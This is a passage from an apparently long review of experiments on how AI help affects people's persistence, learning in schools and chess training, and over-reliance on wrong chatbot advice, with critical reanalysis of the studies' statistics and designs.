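A larger loss of persistence should also show up in other experiments that give people AI and then remove it. Three such experiments from the second half of 2026 found no clear loss of unaided accuracy or game performance after AI help, though they measured giving up less directly than Liu and colleagues did.

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, also used fractions. They randomly assigned 704 people in the United Kingdom to practise without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or both of two features meant to discourage copying. On the unaided test, people who had practised without AI solved 65 percent of the problems, and people who had used AI without either feature solved 62 percent. Given the size of the two groups and the spread of their scores, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 11 percentage points to a gain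 of about 5. That range includes both no effect and the six-point loss in the second experiment by Liu and colleagues.

The participants also used AI less. The assistant gave only guidance unless someone asked for a solution, and people who had AI without either feature asked for the full answer on only 18 percent of the practice problems. Participants knew in advance that the test would measure what they could do alone, which gave them a reason to practise.

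*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 111 people who played a puzzle in the board game Othello with the help of an AI coach to 100 who played it alone. The coach would reveal the best next move if asked. Players with the coach finished with an average of 27 of the 64 discs, and those without it finished with 22. Everyone then played two more puzzles alone, and the people who had used AI finished with an average of a quarter of a disc more than the others. The interval for that difference ran from 0.58 discs fewer to 1.09 more, so any loss from using AI was probably small.

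The third experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, paid people for correct answers to logic puzzles. It had 124 American graduates arrange six objects according to a set of rules. During the middle part of the session, two of the three groups could give up a fraction of a point to learn where one object belonged, and the researchers varied the fraction. Participants earned 18 cents for each puzzle they solved in the final part, which they did without help.

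All three groups were equally accurate in the final part, but people who had been able to buy cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, while those who had never had help took 92. If cheap help had made people give up sooner, they should have spent less time on each puzzle, unless they were also working more slowly. They were probably slower because they had practised less. The study is small, and its "AI" was a simulation that revealed one correct position at a time, so it is a poor guide to what happens when a chatbot supplies the whole solution. Still, it suggests that people who get too little practice may keep trying if a correct answer is worth something to them.

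In some experiments, people did better unaided work after AI help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that gains on a follow-up task were concentrated among people who had both received a lot of AI help and spent a long time on the original task.

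### Why people might give up sooner

A simple model of the decision to continue makes the possible causes easier to compare. Let *p* be a person's own estimate of the chance that more effort will solve the problem, *V* what a solution is worth to them, and *c* how unpleasant the effort seems. They have reason to continue if

*pV* > *c*

AI help could make people give up sooner by lowering *p* or *V*, or by raising *c*. Participants in Liu and colleagues' experiments earned nothing extra for a correct answer, so *V* was probably low for many of them. A small drop in *p* or rise in *c* could then make them skip a question.

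The simplest explanation is that people who have practised less know they are less likely to solve the problem, so their *p* is lower but accurate. In this model, skipping depends on both ability and motivation, whereas Liu and colleagues treat it as a measure of motivation that is independent of ability. Someone who has forgotten how to divide fractions may skip a division problem at once and still be very persistent at problems they understand.

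Liu and colleagues propose two other explanations. One is that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take. Suppose a problem takes someone 90 seconds alone, and they expect it to take that long. After AI answers a series of problems in 10 seconds each, they might come to expect about 20. The problem still takes 90 seconds alone, but that now seems more than four times as long as it should, so *c* rises. The researchers compare this with the way people get used to better circumstances and then find their old ones disappointing. The effect would also reinforce itself, because each use of AI would make unaided work seem slower and so make the next use more attractive.

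Their other explanation is that AI users lose knowledge of their own ability. Someone who struggles with a problem and solves it learns that being stuck for a few minutes does not mean failure, but someone who asks AI after ten seconds has no chance to learn this. The next time they are stuck without AI, their *p* may be too low, and they may give up on a problem they could have solved. A student quoted in the interview study *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026) seemed unsure in this way, expecting at one point to be "more inclined to succeed" at programming without AI and at another to "probably fail".

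Another possible explanation comes from a 1992 theory by the psychologist Robert Eisenberger, who proposed that people can learn to be industrious. When hard work repeatedly leads to a reward, he argued, people come to associate the feeling of effort with the reward and find it less unpleasant. He based the theory on experiments in which people and animals that had earned rewards through hard tasks later worked harder at different ones. AI could reverse this training by providing the reward of a correct answer after almost no effort. People would then have fewer chances to associate effort with success, and *c* would stay high.

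These explanations could all be true, but they lead to different predictions for experiments that nobody appears to have run on AI help. One experiment would delay each of the assistant's answers by the time it would take to work the answer out. Another would tell people accurately how well they could do alone. A third would have people use AI on one kind of problem, such as fractions, and then test them without it on an unrelated kind, such as anagrams.

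| Explanation | Slow the assistant down | Tell people what they can do alone | Test an unrelated skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less practice | People still give up sooner | People still give up sooner | The effect disappears |
| A changed sense of time | The effect disappears | People still give up sooner | Depends on how general the new expectation is |
| Lost knowledge of one's own ability | People still give up sooner | The effect disappears | The effect probably disappears |
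| Less reward for effort | People still give up sooner, because waiting takes no effort | People still give up sooner | People still give up sooner |

Varying the assistant's speed is thus the best way to test whether AI changes people's sense of time, and giving them an unrelated task is the best way to test Eisenberger's theory. If people give up sooner only because they lack practice, they could avoid it by practising, and there would be no need to suppose that AI had changed their character.

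Existing evidence mostly counts against the changed sense of time as an explanation. If that explanation is right, unaided work should feel harder after AI help. Maier and colleagues asked people after the unaided test to rate how much mental effort it had required on a nine-point scale. People who had used AI without either extra feature averaged 7.77, and people who had practised without AI averaged 7.57, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues used a standard workload questionnaire after the unaided Othello puzzles and found no significant difference in effort, frustration or mental demand. However, these questions were about effort in general, and neither team asked whether the work seemed to take too long.

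In the Othello study, people who had earlier had the coach rated their success after playing alone at 2.95 on average, compared with 2.51 for the others, although the two groups had played about equally well. This supports the idea that AI help can distort people's knowledge of their own ability. But the coached group overrated themselves compared with the others, and in the simple model a higher *p* should make them keep trying for longer. They could still tell their better performances from their worse ones, since the correlation between rated success and discs was about as high among them (0.41) as among people who had never had the coach (0.43).

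Maier and colleagues also came close to testing Eisenberger's theory. Some of their participants earned ten points for a correct answer if they had asked for no more than guidance, but only one if they had asked for the full solution. The theory predicts that earning points through effort would make later effort less unpleasant. But this group rated the unaided test as more effortful than any other group did, at 8.09, and solved only 58 percent of the problems. However, the points had no cash value, and the researchers found no evidence that offering them reduced requests for answers. The group had probably not done much more rewarded work than the others, so its results are weak evidence against the theory.

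The flyingpenguin blog post *Skinner’s AI* argues that the original experiments by Liu and colleagues produced withdrawal, which the researchers mistook for a loss of persistence. It describes the result as extinction, the decline of a learned behaviour once its reward stops. Withdrawal means distress or impairment when use stops, and these experiments measured no distress. The impairment could have come from missed practice, which requires no drug-like process. Extinction also fits poorly, because GPT-5 had rewarded asking for help, while the test measured whether people would do fractions. The criticism does raise the possibility that the effect is temporary. If people are only adjusting to the loss of the assistant, they should skip less after a few more unaided problems, but the test had only three problems, too few to show this.

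### Motivation and boredom after AI help

A person can lose interest in a task and still finish it, so researchers have also asked people how they feel about working after AI help. The largest such study is by Wu and colleagues, who published four experiments in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. About 3,500 people did realistic office tasks, such as drafting an email or writing a performance review (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*). Some used ChatGPT for the first task and worked alone on the second, while others did both alone.

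People who switched from working with ChatGPT to working alone reported 11 percent less intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own sake) and 20 percent more boredom. This is the most direct support for the drug comparison's second premise, that unaided effort feels worse after AI use. The percentages are hard to compare with Liu and colleagues' results without knowing how much the ratings varied. They also measure how people felt about the next task, not whether they gave up on it.

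Wu and colleagues attribute the boredom to a loss of control. People who did not feel fully in charge of what they had produced felt less connected to the work. If they are right, the speed of the assistant matters less than who makes the decisions, and slowing it down would not help. Alternatively, a routine email may seem dull after a conversation with a chatbot, as it might after any more entertaining activity. Researchers could test this by giving another group an entertaining first task without AI and checking whether they became equally bored afterwards.

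AI can also reduce motivation for the assisted work itself. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) compared creative work that people did with AI and work they did alone. People had less intrinsic motivation for the work with AI. Their extrinsic motivation, which comes from outside rewards such as money or praise, was also lower, but by less than half as much. This suggests that people enjoy the process of creative work less when they use AI but still care about the result. They also felt more guilt and shame about the work with AI. These findings concern AI-assisted work, so they do not show whether the feelings carry over to a later task without AI.

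In interviews for *Why Put in This Much Effort?*, 8 of the 13 programming students who used AI said they felt less accomplished when they did. Those who relied on it most described the greatest loss of satisfaction. One said that AI takes away the feeling of "I did this on my own." The group was small, and students who already disliked programming may have relied on AI more.

These findings count against the first premise of the drug comparison, because people who hand over the work seem to get less of the reward they are supposed to crave. They may still choose AI because it saves time or because everyone around them uses it, but continuing to use it for those reasons is closer to the translator's lock-in than to seeking a high.

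## What students learn when AI helps them

People who had used AI in the fraction and reading experiments by Liu and colleagues may have scored lower only because they had practised less. That possibility is a flaw in a study of persistence, but lost practice is the main worry in a classroom, because the purpose of an exercise is to practise. A student who gets the solution from an AI system may receive full marks without acquiring the skill.

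### Why difficult practice can teach more

Suppose a student has 20 French words to learn. If she reads the list ten times, every word soon looks familiar. If she instead covers the translations and tries to recall them, she works more slowly and makes many mistakes, but she will probably remember more words a week later. The psychologist Robert Bjork calls obstacles of this kind desirable difficulties. Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, lists several others, including spreading practice over time, mixing topics and producing an answer instead of recognizing it. He also cites a review of 50 experiments in real educational settings, which found that students consistently learned more when they practiced recalling the material.

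Productive struggle is effortful work on a problem that feels slow but produces lasting learning. Hamsa Bastani, a Wharton professor who helped run two of the main experiments on AI and learning, told the school's online magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, that it involves tasks that are "challenging but achievable". In a 2008 study that Barcaui cites, Manu Kapur found that students learned more from instruction if they had struggled with the problems first. But difficulty does not always help. A noisy room makes studying harder without helping students remember the material longer, and a problem far beyond a student's ability may teach them nothing.

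A teacher therefore has to decide how much help to give and when, which *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) calls a core challenge in educational science. Researchers distinguish instrumental help, which is just enough for the student to continue, from executive help, which completes the problem or the next step for them. According to studies that Li and colleagues review, students who seek executive help tend to learn less afterwards. But weaker students may ask for more answers, so this pattern alone doesn't show that getting the answers caused them to learn less.

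Practice scores can mislead students and teachers. Desirable difficulties cause mistakes during practice, so a student with a lower score may be learning more. When students use AI, their scores also reflect the tool's work.

### Two chatbots in mathematics lessons

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two kinds of AI help on nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, in sessions covering about 15 percent of the mathematics curriculum in three grades. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, one group practised with GPT Base, a chat window similar to ChatGPT that would give direct answers. Another used GPT Tutor, which had the same kind of model but drew on teachers' input and guided students with hints. A control group practised without AI. All three groups then took an exam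 without help.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that students with GPT Base scored 48 percent higher than the control group in practice, and those with GPT Tutor 127 percent higher. On the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17 percent lower than the control group. Those who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as the control group, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that he had not expected AI to harm learning.

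These percentages are relative to the control group's scores. For another group to score 127 percent higher in practice, the control group must have averaged below 44 percent, so the problems were hard for these students. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) converts the 17 percent loss on the exam to 0.19 standard deviations, a small effect by the usual convention. The students took the exam in the same 90-minute session as the practice, so the result does not show how much they remembered later.

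Practice scores can be a poor measure of learning. Students who used GPT Tutor did more than twice as well in practice as the control group, which had no AI, but they learned no more. GPT Tutor's safeguards seem to have kept the AI from harming students' learning, but not to have improved it.

Bastani and colleagues think that students used GPT Base as a "crutch". The students may also have learned wrong methods from its mistakes. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning: A Simulated Randomized Control Trial*, which recreates the experiment with simulated students, explains that the original researchers considered both possibilities. GPT Tutor was less likely to give answers, but it was also more accurate because the researchers put the correct solution to each problem in its instructions. Comparing it with GPT Base therefore cannot show which difference protected the students.

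### Chess players who could ask for the answer

In a later experiment, Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani (*Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning*, 2025) varied only whether learners could ask for a solution. According to Glessmer (*Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, 2026), the participants were 216 chess club members who had all trained for at least a year, and about half were aged 18 or under. They practised at home for 12 weeks on a platform the researchers had built, for a base payment of $10 and bonuses of up to $150.

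The researchers' web page *AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes a platform where players faced a chess program set to their own level. At important moments, the platform alerted players that the position had a best move, without revealing it. After they moved, the platform either confirmed that they had found the best move or showed it to them with an explanation. The researchers randomly assigned players to two groups. Both received these alerts, but one group also had a button that revealed the best move before they played. Players in either group could therefore learn the best move, but only those with the button could skip looking for it.

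After 12 weeks, players without the button had improved by 64 percent and players with it by 30 percent, Poulidis reports in *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* (INSEAD Knowledge). The groups still differed in further tests weeks after the training ended. A temporary slump from losing the button would probably have passed by then, so these later results are better evidence of poor learning than a test taken minutes after the help ends.

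Players with the button also completed 24 percent fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing less would reduce a gain of 64 percent to about 49 percent. The actual gain was 30 percent, so playing less would explain under half of the gap. Poulidis attributes the losses to requests for help with positions that were difficult but within the player's ability. Asking about trivial or hopelessly hard positions made little difference. This fits the idea of productive struggle, but players chose when to ask, so comparing types of request is less reliable than comparing the two groups.

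Glessmer notes that both groups improved more than club members who had not taken part. The researchers had not assigned those members at random, and they may have been less keen on chess, but the result gives no reason to think that the players would have been better off without AI.

In the first week, players with the button used it about 5 times per game. By the twelfth week, they used it 11 times, or once every three or four moves. During training, they initially played better than the group without the button, but that group eventually caught up. Strong players relied on the button as much as weak ones did. It reduced learning less for players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the experiment, but they still learned less than similar players without it.

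Many of the players knew that the button was bad for them. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Others said it made them feel less accomplished. When the researchers asked the players with the button what training they would choose in future, 40 percent picked "no tips", the most popular answer. Glessmer interprets this as a wish to avoid the temptation altogether.

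*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) uses a mathematical model of junior researchers to explain why someone might prefer not to have access to AI. If resisting temptation takes effort, having access to AI can make a researcher worse off even if they never use it. The model also allows AI to increase what some researchers learn, so it doesn't imply that they should always avoid AI.

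The players' behaviour is the closest evidence so far for the fifth premise of the drug comparison, that people continue against their own considered wishes. But regretting a click is much milder than repeatedly trying to stop and failing. The platform also had a leaderboard that ranked players partly on their performance, which may have given them a reason to click. A player could have chosen a better ranking over long-term improvement at chess without any loss of control.

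### Tests after 45 days and after a week

Barcaui tested memory after a much longer delay than most researchers do. He randomly assigned 120 business students at a Brazilian university to learn about artificial intelligence with ChatGPT or without any chatbot. They had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation for a small group of other students. About 45 days later, he invited them back without saying why and gave those who came 20 multiple-choice questions. The 43 ChatGPT users scored 57.5 percent on average, and the 42 other students scored 68.5 percent (effect size *d* = −0.68, interval −1.12 to −0.24).

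The ChatGPT users also reported studying less, 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for this, the gap in scores shrank from 1.1 points to 0.65 on a ten-point scale. He concluded that AI harms learning by more than the shorter study time explains. But the adjustment compares the groups at about 4.5 hours of study, which is more than one standard deviation from either group's average, so few students studied for close to that long.

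Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. Barcaui gives an interval of 0.19 to 1.11 for the adjusted gap, but his standard errors for the two adjusted averages imply a wider interval that just includes zero. His test statistic for the difference in study time is 4.92, but his averages and standard deviations give about 10.8. The main comparison of test scores has no such problem, so it is reasonable to conclude that the ChatGPT users remembered less. It is unclear how much of the difference came from their shorter study time.

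Barcaui also argues that the ChatGPT users forgot faster, but his experiment cannot show this because nobody took a test just after studying. His graph of forgetting starts both groups at 100 percent, but the ChatGPT users may have learned less to begin with and forgotten at the same rate. Also, 29 percent of the students missed the final test, and Barcaui did not check whether the control group had avoided AI.

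Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in a study of 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay about it. The researchers randomly assigned some students to rooms where they could use any AI tool and had ChatGPT open in the browser, and others to rooms where AI was forbidden. All the students then took a short test without help. About a week later, they took a longer test and wrote another essay, again without help.

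The control group answered 56.3 percent of the questions on the first test correctly, and students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher. A week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead. Each gain is 0.27 standard deviations, which is about a third of a question on the five-question first test and half a question on the ten-question second test. The reported p-values imply that the true gain could be anywhere from about half a point to 13 points on the first test, and from half a point to 10 on the second. Only about two-thirds of the students who were allowed AI used it, so the effect of using it may be larger.

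Proctors' observations and the students' own reports suggest that about 5 percent of the control group cheated on the first test, compared with about 17 percent of the students who had been allowed AI. Contractor and Reyes estimate that the cheating could explain at most a third of the gain on that test.

While they had AI, students wrote slightly better essays than the control group, but chance could explain the difference. A week later, without AI, they scored about 0.4 points out of ten higher than the control group for style and for relevance to the question. They also scored higher for accuracy, evidence, organization and overall quality, but chance could explain those differences. Students with the lowest grades gained almost nothing on the knowledge tests, so AI might widen the gap between weak and strong students.

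Contractor and Reyes found from the chat logs that 49 percent of AI users had worked with the tool, mainly by asking it to explain things, while 32 percent had it do the work for them, mainly by drafting text. This second group's first essays were 0.54 standard deviations better than the control group's, but the advantage had disappeared a week later. Their gain on the knowledge test also fell, from 0.33 to 0.19 standard deviations, which chance could explain. The students who had worked with the tool kept a larger gain, which fell from 0.44 to 0.29.

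As in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, students chose how to use the tool, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in the topic. But even the students who handed the writing over to it showed no sign of having learned less than the control group.

Barcaui suggests that AI gives students "borrowed competence", a feeling of mastery that comes from the tool's fluent explanations. He did not measure this, but Contractor and Reyes asked students to rate their own knowledge before the first test. Students with and without AI gave almost identical ratings, although those with AI then did better on the test. The control group overestimated AI's benefit, guessing on average that it would have raised their score on the later test by 25 points, about five times the actual effect.

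### How much time students spend

The two experiments differed in their topics, their students and the delay before the last test, but the difference in study time may matter most. Barcaui's students could stop whenever they felt ready, and those with ChatGPT stopped much sooner. Contractor and Reyes kept their students in a room with little else to do. Those with AI spent as long on the task as the others, but less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. They also enjoyed the task 13 percent more. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result may not hold where students use AI to finish early.

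*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), a study of Chinese schools, suggests that many do. The researchers analysed 30 months of records for 26,811 students aged roughly 12 to 18 in one county and asked the students when they had started using AI. They then compared the change in each user's scores after that date with the change over the same months among students who never used AI. Before the users started, the two groups had almost identical scores.

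Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18 percent and their average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores on monthly exams without AI had fallen by 20 percent. About 81 percent of the users finished their homework faster than the quickest students without AI, which suggests that they were having AI do it for them. Users who spent as long on homework as students without AI got similar exam scores. Among users with above-average homework scores, higher homework scores predicted lower exam scores, according to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost*.

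| Study | Time with AI | Time without AI | Later result without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barcaui | 3.2 hours | 5.8 hours | AI users scored 11 points lower after 45 days |
| Contractor and Reyes | 32.4 minutes | 32.6 minutes | Students allowed AI scored 5 points higher after a week |
| Strömberg and colleagues | 45 minutes per assignment | 64 minutes per assignment | AI users' exam scores fell 20 percent within six months |

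Strömberg and colleagues could not randomly assign students to use AI. A student who loses interest in school might start using AI and stop revising in the same month, and AI would wrongly appear to have caused the drop in exam results. The researchers reply that only five students who weren't using AI had results that fell 20 percent over six months, so an ordinary loss of interest is unlikely to explain the average. The study also relied on students to remember when they had started using AI, sometimes years earlier, although teachers had told them to check the dates on their accounts.

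The size of the effect is harder to accept. The fall is 1.4 standard deviations, about seven times the loss in the Turkish experiment. Strömberg and colleagues compare the two in percentages, which makes them look similar, at 20 percent against the 17 percent that Bastani and colleagues found. The figure in standard deviations is inflated because average scores across many subjects vary less between students than scores in a single subject, but even after allowing for this, the loss is more than three times as large. Months of skipped homework should do more damage than a single session, though probably few teachers would expect this much.

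The researchers also report losses of 18 percent on the college entrance exam and 24 percent on the high-school entrance exam among students who had used AI for at least two years. Few had used it that long, because use was rare before 2024. The average loss on these exams among all users was about 7 percent. The estimated loss on monthly exams after five months of use fell from about 25 percent in early 2023 to 16 percent by June 2025, even though AI systems improved greatly over that period. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students or teachers were adapting.

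First-year physics students at Harvard learned more in less time with a specially designed AI tutor than in an active class, according to an experiment by Kestin and colleagues that Strömberg and colleagues cite. Contractor and Reyes combined their own estimates with 22 others from 13 randomized experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. The tools in these experiments differed so much that the average is a poor guide to the effect of any one of them. Losses often came from tools that could do the practice for students, and gains from tools that coached them.

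### Using AI or thinking less

If lost effort explains poor learning, then among people who ask AI for help equally often, those who think longer before asking should learn more. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* examines this with the logic puzzles in which people could pay to learn where one object belonged. The researchers calculated each participant's "solo share", the fraction of the time on a puzzle that the person worked before asking for help, averaged across puzzles. Someone who asks after 90 seconds of a two-minute puzzle has a solo share of 0.75 on that puzzle, and someone who never asks has a solo share of 1.

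The researchers estimated each person's ability before and after the period with AI by combining accuracy and speed. They then modelled the expected change in ability, *δ*, as

*δ* = *α*₀ + *α*₁*θ* + *α*₂*S*

where *θ* is the person's initial ability and *S* is their solo share. A positive *α*₂ means that people who worked alone for longer improved more. The estimate was 0.125, with a 95 percent interval from 0.002 to 0.246. For an average participant, one more minute of independent work during the 20-minute period went with answers that were 1.5 percent more accurate and 2.5 percent faster on the final puzzles. When the researchers replaced solo share with the number of requests for help, the estimate was almost exactly zero, with an interval from −0.122 to 0.124.

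The researchers conclude that losing independent reasoning matters more than how often people use AI, but the evidence for this is weak. About half of each interval overlaps with the other, so the data hardly show that solo share is the better predictor. It did, however, predict the final results slightly better for people the researchers had left out when fitting the model. People also chose how long to think before asking, so those who enjoy logic puzzles may have both thought longer and improved more. The researchers describe the link as an association.

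The experiment did randomize the price of help. Between the first and last puzzles, people who could not get help improved by an average of 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those who could buy expensive help by 1.66, and those who could buy cheap help by 1.32. We would expect this order if easy help reduced learning, but a difference as large as the one between cheap help and no help would arise by chance about one time in ten. The price also had only a modest effect on behaviour, and about 40 percent of the people who could buy help never did.

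Practice scores were also misleading in this experiment. The researchers used people's performance while help was available to predict how well they would do on the final puzzles. The predictions were too high for people who had asked for help and too low for people who had not.

### The MIT essay study and "cognitive debt"

Time spent working alone is only an indirect sign of mental effort. To look for more direct evidence, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, they recorded 54 people as they wrote essays in three sessions. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and a third had no tools.

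The researchers used these recordings to calculate connectivity, a measure of how closely the signals from different parts of the brain are related. Connectivity was weaker in groups that had more outside help, and weakest in the ChatGPT group. Members of that group also had trouble quoting from their own essays. Chow, a journalist at TIME, reported that they put in less effort with each essay and that many were copying and pasting by the end.

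The researchers called the harm they suspected "cognitive debt". The name resembles "technical debt", which comes from a metaphor the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992. As *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) explains, he compared releasing immature code to borrowing, because it saves time now but can slow later work almost to a standstill. By analogy, a student who avoids the effort of writing an essay today would find it harder to write or think alone later.

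Weak connectivity during a task does not show a later loss of ability. People's leg muscles are less active on an electric bicycle than on an ordinary one because the motor does some of the work. To find out whether the riders' legs had become weaker, researchers would have to switch off the motor and compare the riders with similar people who had never had one. The recordings from the first three sessions are like measurements taken with the motor on. People who let ChatGPT write sentences did not have to plan or compose them, so their brains would probably show weaker connectivity even if their abilities had not changed.

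The trouble with quoting has a similar explanation. People remember sentences better when they wrote them than when they pasted them. This is a real drawback if the essay was meant to teach them its content, but it isn't evidence that their memory got worse.

The fourth session came closer to testing for a lasting effect. People who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, and people who had written without tools now used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users showed less engagement than people who had written alone from the start. But only 18 of the 54 participants completed this session, about nine in each group. With so few people, one or two unusual participants can change the average considerably, and those who came back may have differed from those who did not. The former ChatGPT users had also written three fewer unaided essays during the study than the comparison group, so they may just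 have had less practice.

Even a reliable difference in that session would not show how their writing had been affected. EEG engagement does not measure skill, and practice can reduce the effort people need for the same result. A stronger experiment would have many more people write unaided before and after months of using ChatGPT, and have graders judge the essays without knowing who had used it.

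Kosmyna told Scientific American, in *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, that the study did not show "dumbness in the brain" and cannot show whether habitual use changes how people think in the long term. According to The Decoder's *MIT study shows cognitive debt through ChatGPT*, the researchers also point out that they tested only one AI system and that EEG cannot precisely locate activity deep in the brain. The abstract of *Your Brain on ChatGPT* is more forceful. It describes ChatGPT users as having "consistently underperformed" over four months and raises concerns about the long-term effects on education. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue for a more conservative reading of the results in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*.

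## Over-reliance and learning in office and software work

Copying an answer from AI mostly harms a student's own learning, but an employee may also send a wrong answer to a client or build it into a program. Experiments on AI at work have therefore examined both whether people notice its mistakes and whether they learn from the tasks it helps them with.

### How to test for over-reliance

To study over-reliance, researchers look at what people do when an AI system is wrong, because someone who accepts a correct answer may have checked it carefully or not at all. But rejecting good advice can be as harmful as accepting bad advice, according to *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a paper on how people use chatbots to search for information.

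A person who rejected every answer from an AI tool would score perfectly on a test that included only wrong answers. A fairer test compares how often people follow the tool when it is right with how often they follow it when it is wrong. A larger difference means they are better at telling good advice from bad.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why both figures matter. The AI advice in this experiment was correct on 75 percent of trials, and the researchers varied how they presented it. With one interface, people followed 67.8 percent of the correct advice and 56.2 percent of the incorrect advice. With a second, they followed 77.4 percent and 64.6 percent. They accepted more incorrect advice with the second interface, but were about equally good at telling correct from incorrect advice with both. Because most of the advice was correct, following more of it raised the share of trials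 on which people accepted correct advice or rejected incorrect advice from about 62 percent to about 67 percent.

### Experiments with planted errors

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments using questions that are easy to answer quickly and wrongly. In a well-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind first, but the correct answer is five cents.

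In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven questions alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. People with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones.

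Shaw and Nave treat following a wrong answer from the chatbot as a sign of cognitive surrender. But the planted answers were mistakes that people often make by themselves, and participants without the chatbot got more than half of the questions wrong. If someone had already thought of ten cents when the chatbot gave that answer, it confirmed their mistake rather than replacing a better judgement. The 79.8 percent figure therefore probably overstates how often the chatbot changed people's minds.

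Accuracy is a better measure of the harm, because the researchers decided at random who had the chatbot. People without it answered 45.8 percent of the questions correctly. Those who had it answered 71.0 percent correctly when it was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong, including the questions on which they did not consult it. If *q* is the share of questions on which the chatbot is right, the expected accuracy of people who have it is

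71.0*q* + 31.5(1 − *q*)

This equals 45.8 when *q* is about 0.36, so if people trusted the chatbot equally regardless of its accuracy, they would do better with it than without it as long as it was right more than about 36 percent of the time. In the experiment, the chatbot was wrong on about half of the questions, and people using it still averaged about 51 percent. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", according to Daily AI News' *Cognitive surrender leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. But an average is a poor guide in work where one serious mistake outweighs many small improvements.

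The chatbot also increased people's confidence, which they rated at 77 percent on average, compared with 65 percent among those working alone. People who had received more wrong answers were not clearly less confident.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people still admit ignorance when AI offers them an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could decline to answer any question. The researchers chose details that online texts rarely mention, and the AI model they used almost always got them wrong.

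In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 percent. Across the experiments, when nothing was at stake, people with AI answered 9.2 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5 percent for those without it. The AI must therefore have led some people to give up correct answers they knew or could have guessed. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

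The participants had little reason to expect such poor advice. Several more capable models that the researchers tried were often right about five of the six questions. People may have been trusting a usually reliable source on a topic where it happened to fail. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually correct.

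### Whether pay and feedback help

People in an experiment may accept wrong answers because they lose nothing by being wrong. To test this, Marcoccia and colleagues offered some participants 10 cents for each correct answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither paid nor charged them for declining. In one experiment, they repeated these rules before every question. People with AI then consulted it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3. The share of questions they answered correctly rose from 11 to 16 percent, and the share they declined rose from 2 to 8 percent.

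With the same money at stake, people without AI declined to answer 41 percent of the questions and got 27 percent right. At these rates, a person would lose about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it. The loss with AI was large compared with the basic payment of 30 pence, but most people still answered.

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each question. In their third, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. The table shows how well participants in these experiments told right answers from wrong ones.

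| Experiment and condition | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, one interface | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, another interface | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Shaw and Nave, second experiment, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Shaw and Nave, second experiment, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
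| Shaw and Nave, third experiment, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Shaw and Nave, third experiment, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

Pay and feedback led people to reject more than twice as many wrong answers and accept slightly more right ones. Without them, chance could explain the small difference between how often people in that experiment followed right and wrong answers.

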